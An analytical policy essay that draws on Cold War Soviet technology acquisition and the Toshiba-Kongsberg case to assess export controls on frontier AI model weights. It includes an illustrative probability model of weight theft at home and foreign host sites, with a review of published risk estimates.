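The fullest public account based on the Farewell documents is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It is unsigned, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told a recipient in a cover note (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*) that the paper's graphics and style might look familiar.

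The paper describes two programmes. In the first, the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) gathered requests from 12 industries for specific documents and pieces of equipment. One request was for technical documents on IBM's 370 computers, which Soviet engineers were copying. The VPK set a budget for each request and assigned it to the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence) or another collector. It recorded more than 3,500 requests as fully met between 1976 and 1980.

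In the second programme, trade officials and intelligence officers bought manufacturing equipment in bulk, often through Western middlemen who used front companies and false paperwork. The Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment in about a decade, some of it legally. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, ran more than 75 firms for this kind of trade. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the illegal trade was probably worth far more money than everything the VPK collected.

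Export controls mainly affect the second programme, because a middleman needs a licence or a way to avoid needing one. But the best-known statistics are about the first programme.

### What the percentages count

The most quoted figure came from Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of central intelligence, who testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 1982. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), which published his statement, interprets it to mean that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations had acquired about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology, by both open and secret methods. A press report, *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*, made the much stronger claim that the 70 percent came from "espionage activities".

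The difference matters because Soviet intelligence officers collected a great deal legally, for example by attending conferences and ordering public reports. In *Scientific Communication and National Security*, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), six panel members with high security clearances, attributed the 70 percent figure to one official's public suggestion. They added that most of the remainder came from legal purchases and open publications.

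A second panel returned to the question in 1987. Its findings are in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, which also gives a figure of about 70 percent, but this one is the share of acquired items that were under Western export controls.

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% (Inman) | Militarily significant technology that intelligence services acquired, openly or secretly | One official's estimate, with no published method |
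| 60 to 70% (Office of the Secretary of Defense) | VPK requests that intelligence services fully met | Leaves out the bulk trade programme, and several agencies could get credit for one request |
| About 90% (same source) | The same, for the requests the Soviets judged most significant | Rests on Soviet judgements of a few hundred items |
| About 90% (same source) | Documents acquired each year that were unclassified | Measures volume, not value |
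| About 70% (National Academies) | Acquired items under Western export controls | A Soviet estimate, which covers theft and illegal trade together |

The two figures of about 90 percent are compatible. Most of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified, but a disproportionate share of the most prized items came through the intelligence services.

Accounts of how often the collectors succeeded also differ. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that they met about a third of VPK requests each year, at least in part. The National Academies reported half for the five years to 1980. Weiss reported two-thirds to three-quarters, but only for Line X, the KGB's technology collectors. The figures may differ partly because they cover different periods. Unmet requests stayed on the list, so if collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year, they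 would have met 56 percent of any year's requests after two years and 70 percent after three.

All these numbers depend on what Soviet officials told their superiors, and the National Academies warned that those officials had reason to inflate their successes. The figures are still good evidence that spying mattered a great deal, but they don't reliably show its exact share.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

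The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules was a sale that began in October 1980, when the KGB told an executive of Wako Koeki, a Japanese trading company, that it wanted a robot to make propellers for large ships. Wako Koeki put the Soviet buyers in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba.

Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could cut metal along nine axes, which lets a shipyard shape propeller blades very precisely. Smoother, more exact blades make a submarine quieter and so harder to detect. The Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the computerised controllers. CoCom's rules barred such sales, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. The first machines reached Leningrad in the early 1980s.

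CoCom learned of the sale only because Kazuo Kumagai, a Wako Koeki employee, reported it in December 1985. The case became public in 1987. Japanese prosecutors charged two Toshiba Machine executives, who received suspended sentences, and Congress imposed sanctions on both manufacturers.

Every machine needed an export licence, but all of them were shipped anyway. The Soviet Union got them without theft because two companies in allied countries wanted the business and officials accepted a false description of the machines. The equivalent for model weights would be a host abroad that lies about its owners or customers to get a licence, which inspectors might catch.

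It is harder to establish how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Soviet submarines began getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the KGB until 1985, had given Moscow naval secrets that probably showed how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also listed a sound analyser, obtained by the GRU, among the Western products used to make the submarines quieter. The machines may well have helped the shipyards make better propellers in quantity, but they were one of several causes of the quieting.

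### Whether theft made the controls pointless

The 1987 panel came close to the modern theft objection when it judged espionage the most valuable channel for the Soviet military and stated that export controls do not solve the problem. For example, William Bell, a US citizen and radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, needed no export licence to get the secret documents he sold to Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, he advanced Soviet radar technology by about five years.

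The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, the summary of the panel's 1987 study, still supports export controls, but narrower ones that all the allies would share. The panel called an extensive system centred on the United States futile because the Soviets could get similar goods elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser's objection to AI controls, that Chinese laboratories already offer comparable models, is closer to this argument than to the one about spies.

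Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the panel's study had energised supporters of looser controls, but that the Toshiba scandal then set them back. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein, 1987) cited the recent leaks from allied countries as a sign of the controls' importance. The scandal had exposed weak enforcement in Japan and Norway, so it was a better argument for inspecting exports than for adding goods to the control list.

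The panel argued for keeping controls because they slowed Soviet collection and made it more expensive. As evidence, it cited the budget of the VPK, a commission that set aside about half a billion roubles a year for its requests, which US analysts valued at $1.4 billion. That comes to 2.5 billion roubles over the five years to 1980, while Soviet officials recorded research savings of about 1.4 billion roubles. If Moscow spent the whole fund, it spent more than it saved by that measure. However, the recorded savings covered only part of what it acquired and didn't include the value of getting a weapon years earlier. Much of the money also went on military secrets, which would have been expensive to obtain even without controls on civilian goods.

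Large computers are a clearer example of denial. In 1974 President Nixon approved guidelines, which Weiss had helped draft, that allowed the sale of somewhat more powerful computers to the Soviet bloc but prohibited the sale of the largest. Soviet engineers then had to design their own, with whatever technology Line X could steal. According to Weiss, Line X never got the design of a supercomputer, and Soviet scientists could not build one on their own. Weiss had a stake in the policy's success, but he could cite Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who called the lack of a domestic supercomputer the most striking sign of Soviet backwardness.

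The overall technology gap is weaker evidence, partly because people measured it so differently. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought that stolen and purchased equipment had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. Defence officials wanted stricter controls at the time, so they had a reason to emphasise Soviet gains. The 1987 panel put the Soviet lag in most dual-use technology at 5–10 years and saw no sign that it was shrinking. Sagdeev later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

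Even a lasting gap would not prove that the controls worked, because the Soviet Union might have stayed behind without them. The National Academies described a Soviet research system that rewarded innovation poorly and isolated scientists from one another and from the factories that might use their results. Dependence on copying may have added to the lag, since engineers who copied an IBM computer inherited a design that IBM was already replacing.

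Catching spies affected espionage more directly than licensing did. Vetrov named more than 200 Line X officers, and NATO governments used his information to expel or expose about 200 intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss believed that this broke Line X in Europe. The CIA and the Pentagon also arranged for Soviet collectors to obtain flawed chips, turbines and plans. By Weiss's account, this would hurt the KGB even if it discovered the trick, because it would then have to distrust everything it stole.

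### Whether controls drive a country to steal

A government that loses lawful access to something has more reason to steal it. Nover reported this concern about China, and the Soviet Union switched to an illegal route in at least one case. Before 1980 it legally bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon used to make chips. After Western governments restricted the sales, it kept acquiring silicon through middlemen, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The restriction very probably caused the switch, since the product stayed the same and the route changed after the restriction, but the Soviet Union switched to smuggling rather than spying.

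The evidence for a shift to spying is less clear. The Soviet Union reorganised and strengthened its technology espionage in 1970, four years before Nixon's computer guidelines but two decades after CoCom's embargo began. Relations then improved, and the increase in lawful contact gave the KGB opportunities to spy that a stricter policy would have prevented. Soviet delegations began to tour American companies, and about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers.

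In 1982 US intelligence agencies predicted that tighter controls elsewhere would push Soviet collectors towards universities. The panel that year declined to draw a conclusion. By 1985 the number of American academic centres on Soviet target lists had risen from about 20 to more than 60. The rise fits the prediction, but tighter controls may not have caused it. Much of the rise came in the late 1970s and early 1980s, before the main tightening could have had much effect, and Soviet planners were becoming more interested in new technologies that universities were developing.

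About 70 percent of the items the Soviet Union acquired were under Western export controls, both in 1976–80 and in the stricter years that followed. The tighter controls may have had no effect. But governments were also adding items to the control lists, which would have raised the share if Soviet collectors kept acquiring the same things. That increase could have hidden a drop caused by the tighter controls. The 1987 panel thought it was too early to judge.

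In late October 2018, the US Commerce Department cut off Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip company, from American technology. Days later, the Justice Department announced charges that Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner UMC had stolen designs from the American chipmaker Micron. The alleged theft dated from around 2016, so the export control can't have caused it. UMC pleaded guilty to a trade secret offence in 2020, and a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

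In February 2023 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The order of events fits the theory better here, because ASML had been unable to ship its best machines to China since 2019, and the United States had imposed broad chip controls four months before the disclosure. But ASML did not say why the employee took the data, and a competitor would have wanted it even without export controls.

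Sanctions may have played a larger part in a Russian case. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing chip-making information to Russia. Russian firms could no longer get such help lawfully from Western suppliers, which is a plausible motive, though spies had sought Western chip technology for decades before those sanctions.

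Intelligence services mostly describe what spies are after, not what they would have done under other rules. The Dutch military intelligence service reported in 2024 that Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* describes how, before Huawei's rise and therefore before the recent chip controls, middlemen passed on restricted goods and people stole technology to start businesses in China.

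Controls and theft occurred together in these cases. To establish whether the controls caused the theft, researchers would have to compare attempts to steal newly controlled technologies with attempts to steal similar uncontrolled ones, before and after the controls began. They would also have to account for changes in detection, because companies and police watch a technology more closely once a government has declared it sensitive.

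A licence requirement for closed weights should push China towards theft less than a ban on silicon or chips does. American developers were not offering to sell Chinese laboratories the weights of their best models, so the requirement takes little away from them. It would have more effect on a Gulf company that had expected to host a model and was refused. Blocking Chinese companies from using the models is more likely to lead to theft of the weights, because it takes away something those companies have been getting.

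### Where the comparison with weights fails

The Soviet Union often took a long time to copy a stolen Western product. A National Academies panel noted that American companies needed considerable time and care to set up production in their own foreign subsidiaries, even when they had every manufacturing detail. A Soviet factory with one smuggled chip had to work out how to make it and then find the materials, machines and skilled workers. The panel therefore thought losing a few units of most products would have little military significance.

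Stolen weights, by contrast, run immediately on a small cluster of suitable chips. The difficulty of copying protected the West even when its export controls failed, but it gives almost no protection against the theft of weights. One such theft could therefore do much more damage than the theft of one computer did.

The closest Cold War equivalent to a frontier model is what the panel called keystone equipment, such as precision grinders for ball bearings. A few of these machines could help a factory make many other products, and the panel considered them worth controlling even when most finished goods were not. One copy of a model can likewise write software or look for security flaws indefinitely. But a grinder has to be shipped past customs officers. Several companies had to cooperate to get the Toshiba machines to Leningrad, which is how someone like Kumagai came to know about them, whereas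 a hacker can copy weights without that kind of help.

Other differences favour a control on weights. CoCom covered so many goods that officials struggled to focus on the important ones. In 1985 American exporters filed 122,606 licence applications, and the National Academies estimated that 40 percent of US exports of non-military manufactured goods required prior approval. Under the 2025 rule, BIS would have had only a handful of developers to watch. CoCom also needed Japan and Norway to enforce its rules as strictly as the United States did. BIS would have depended less on allied governments, since American companies held most of the closed weights the rule was meant to protect.

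Stolen weights also lose value faster than most of what the Soviet Union took. Documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved Soviet designers about five years and shaped aircraft that flew for decades. A six-month delay would have made little difference to a Soviet radar programme, but a thief who gets model weights six months late could find that the developer has already replaced the model.

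## A worked estimate of what a control can add

How much security a licence requirement adds depends on how likely thieves are to steal the weights from the home site, how likely they are to steal them abroad, and how many copies exist. A simple model shows how these factors combine. Its probabilities are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

### One home site and two host sites

Suppose a developer keeps its weights at one home site and at n host sites abroad. In any year, thieves steal them from the home site with probability p and from each host site with probability q. Suppose too that events at one site don't affect the others. The developer avoids a theft only if every site holds out, so the chance of at least one theft is

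1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

If the government bans the host sites, only p remains. The ban therefore lowers the risk by

(1 − p)(1 − (1 − q)^n).

Here 1 − (1 − q)^n is the chance that at least one host site loses the weights, and 1 − p is the chance that the home site doesn't. A ban prevents a loss only in years when both happen, because in any other year either no host site loses the weights or the thief steals them from the home site anyway.

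If there are two host sites and q is 10 percent, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights in a year is 19 percent. If p is 20 percent, a ban cuts the total risk from 35.2 to 20 percent. If p is 60 percent, it cuts the risk only from 67.6 to 60 percent.

The critics are right that the ban achieves less when the home site is weak. In this example, a weak home site halves the reduction in risk, from 15.2 percentage points to 7.6. If p reached 95 percent, the ban would remove about one point. But p depends on the attacker as well as the site. A criminal gang might have a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights from the home site and a 10 percent chance at each host site. The ban would then cut the risk of theft by the gang from 20.6 percent to 2 percent.

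### Securing the sites instead of closing them

BIS could instead leave the host sites open and attach security conditions to the licence. If p is 60 percent and the conditions halve q to 5 percent, the total risk falls to 63.9 percent, so the ban is still better.

The conditions might also improve security at home. A developer may find it simpler to use the same protections everywhere, or BIS could require better home security before granting an export licence. If p then falls to 50 percent, the total is 54.9 percent, which is lower than under the ban even though two more copies exist. The conditions match the ban if p falls to about 55.7 percent. If p starts at 20 percent, it has to fall to 11.4 percent, a much larger reduction.

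When the home site is weak, its security matters more than where the other copies are. If p is 60 percent, cutting p by one point lowers the total risk by 0.81 points, while cutting q by one point at both host sites lowers it by about 0.72. If p is 20 percent, the same cut at the host sites lowers the total risk by about 1.44 points, so the money is better spent abroad.

A government could also ban the host sites and improve the home site, which would cut the risk to 50 percent. But a developer that sends no copies abroad doesn't need a licence, so BIS could not use one to bargain for better security in California and would need a domestic law instead.

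This estimate assumes that moderate security improvements lower p. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, argues that most of the benefits of security come only at SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority state operations. If so, moderate hardening might leave p at 60 percent against China while lowering it substantially against criminals. The ban would then be the better policy against China by 3.9 points.

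### When thieves or copies move

A ban may lead attackers to target the home site. If this raises p from 60 to 65 percent, the ban lowers the total risk by only 2.6 points instead of 7.6. If p rises to 67.6 percent, the ban does not lower the total risk at all.

Some attackers can switch targets more easily than others. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes RAND's top class of operation as costing up to $1 billion and employing about 1,000 people over several years. Even a rich state is unlikely to mount one against every site, so closing a host site could free specialists to work on the developer's own network, an option that a dishonest technician in Abu Dhabi doesn't have.

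If an attacker makes one attempt a year and always picks the easiest site, the risk is the larger of p and q. With p at 60 percent and q at 10 percent, the attacker would choose the home site with or without the ban, so the ban does not reduce the risk. With p at 5 percent instead, the ban halves the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent.

An intelligence service that fails in California may put more effort into the host sites, which would make a ban more valuable. If q doubles to 20 percent in the years when the home site isn't breached, closing the host sites removes 14.4 points of risk, nearly twice as much as before.

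A developer that still needs the capacity might also move the copies, replacing two foreign sites with two more in the United States. If each new site has the same 10 percent risk, the ban adds no security. If the new sites are less secure because no licence conditions apply to them, and each has a 15 percent risk, the total risk rises to 71.1 percent, higher than before the ban.

Thieves might also switch to stealing the methods behind the weights, which no rule about host sites would protect.

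### Flaws that every site shares

The formula assumes that the risk of theft at each site is independent, but a developer often runs the same software at every site. An intelligence service that knows of a flaw the software's maker hasn't discovered can use it in both California and Abu Dhabi. RAND noted that states reuse such attacks cheaply.

Suppose thieves have an 8 percent chance each year of using a shared flaw to take the weights from every site at once, while the overall risks stay at 60 percent for the home site and 10 percent for each host site. The chance of theft through separate causes, such as a bribed guard, is then about 2.2 percent a year at each host site. The total risk is 61.7 percent, and a ban lowers it by 1.7 points instead of 7.6, because in most years when a host site loses the weights, the home site loses them too.

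Fixing the shared flaw would cut the total to 58.4 percent with both host sites still open, compared with 60 percent under a ban. A licence condition that requires fast repairs could therefore also improve security at home, provided the developer installs them there.

This complicates the case for using one standard everywhere, because sites with identical defences can fail together. RAND's higher security levels address this by requiring several independent layers of security, so that a single flaw doesn't expose the whole site. Shared software doesn't affect whether a host government sends police into a data centre, so a ban keeps its full value against that danger.

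### From yearly risk to months of delay

If the yearly risk stays the same, the average wait until the first theft is 1 divided by that risk. For example, a yearly risk of 50 percent gives an average wait of two years. This formula counts the year of the theft as a full year, so it overstates each wait here by six or seven months, but this barely affects the differences between policies.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Average wait | Gain over no control |
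|---|---|---|---|
| p = 20%, no control | 35.2% | 34.1 months | |
| p = 20%, ban on host sites | 20.0% | 60.0 months | 25.9 months |
| p = 60%, no control | 67.6% | 17.8 months | |
| p = 60%, ban on host sites | 60.0% | 20.0 months | 2.2 months |
| p = 60%, conditions halve q | 63.9% | 18.8 months | 1.0 month |
| p = 60%, conditions halve q and lower p to 50% | 54.9% | 21.9 months | 4.1 months |
| p = 60%, ban sends attackers home and p rises to 65% | 65.0% | 18.5 months | 0.7 months |

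Delay is valuable only if it gives someone time to do something useful, because a thief who arrives two months late usually finds a newer model.

Suppose a developer will finish a major security programme in six months. If p is 60 percent and there is no control, the developer has a 57 percent chance of finishing without a theft. A ban raises that chance to 63 percent, and conditions that also lower p to 50 percent raise it to 67 percent. Software companies could use the same six months to repair flaws that the model has found, before criminals have a copy that can find them.

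Delay also matters if the lead is about to become more valuable. The Cipher Brief cited an estimate, made after DeepSeek's success, that China was seven to ten months behind the United States. If a theft would erase that lead, delaying the theft by two months lets the developer keep the lead two months longer. Those months are worth little if the two sides are competing to sell chatbots, but they could be worth a great deal if the developer is automating AI research at the time, because Dean expects a lead in that ability to compound.

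But a state that wants one capable model for long-term weapons research loses little by getting it in March instead of January. If defenders have no plans for using those two months, permanently closing two host sites is a lot to give up for the delay.

### Published estimates of the risk

The available figures for p come from forecasts and small prediction markets, and none measures the risk to one home site over one year. Dean's forecast, a supplement to a scenario called *AI 2027*, drew on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most, and the polls date from April 2025 or earlier.

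Even strong agreement of this kind is compatible with a fairly low p. If the chance of at least one theft over five years is 90 percent, the industry-wide risk is about 37 percent a year. If four developers face equal and independent risks, each has about an 11 percent chance of a theft per year across all its sites. Someone can therefore expect a state to steal a frontier model before 2030 and still believe that most home sites will avoid theft in most years, which is when closing host sites helps most.

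High security doesn't guarantee a low p either. Dean counts a site as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. A site that only just met this standard and faced six independent attempts a year would have a 26 percent chance of losing the weights within the year.

On the prediction site Manifold, traders bet play money on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that hackers had stolen a model's weights. The price in May 2026 implied a 41 percent chance. An account marked as a bot bet against it, estimating the chance at about 25 percent and later at 18 percent. The market's figure is too high for any one company because the question covers four, but it leaves out thefts that a company misses or keeps quiet. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* included a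 question on whether anyone would steal or leak a frontier laboratory's weights before 2030, but only six people had answered it.

Qualitative judgements of the risk of weight theft differ. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported concern among workshop participants that many laboratories' security was still closer to that of a university or a startup. Anthropic said in 2025 that its safeguards made weight theft an unlikely way for someone to get help with a weapon. Both could be right, because Anthropic designed those safeguards to protect against non-state attackers.

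The public record shows little about how likely weight theft is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, apparently not counting leaks such as LLaMA's. Suppose five developers had each held valuable weights for three years. If every theft became public, a clean record would be strong evidence that the yearly risk for each was below about 18 percent. But victims may miss thefts or keep them quiet, so the record doesn't establish that limit.

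Better estimates would require companies to share incident reports and let outsiders audit their security. *AI Security Priorities* ranks incident sharing second in importance and audit methods seventh. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments, which gives them an interest in promoting audits, but the data are scarce regardless.

The value of p may change. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of 111 practitioners, 57 percent of respondents expected AI to favour cyber attackers over defenders in the near term.

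### Whether developers use one standard everywhere

The example in which conditions beat the ban depends on security improving at home as well as abroad. The most direct evidence on this is a dispute about Anthropic. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could access Claude's weights in their own data centres. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud.

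That answer supports the idea of a single standard, but it is a company's statement about itself, and Clinton said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, dealt with the objection. Habryka took this to mean that Anthropic counts the cloud companies' employees as insiders. If so, the host sites can be more exposed even if the same standard applies everywhere, because more people there are insiders whom the standard excludes.

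The two sides also disagreed about how many people that is. Habryka thought Anthropic's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. Another Anthropic representative doubted that thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access to the weights, and expected most of the people covered to be inside Anthropic.

Habryka also offered one of the few published numbers that bear on q. He guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would think it worth trying to take a competitor's weights within the next year, or roughly 2 percent for each company. This estimate covers attempts, not successes. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that the chance of Microsoft even having a team for such work was about zero. Neither figure includes hackers, bribed technicians or host governments, so neither helps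 much in judging whether 10 percent is a reasonable q for a site in the Gulf.

The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded, advises companies in its *Issue Brief* to protect models consistently by enforcing licensing agreements that extend security controls to wherever a partner distributes the model. Developers' practice may differ from this advice.

Outsiders don't even know n. The EU's code of practice asks developers to keep an internal register of every device and location that holds the weights of an unreleased model, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A regulator with access to such registers could count the copies, compare the protections at each site, and then check whether developers that improve security abroad also improve it at home.
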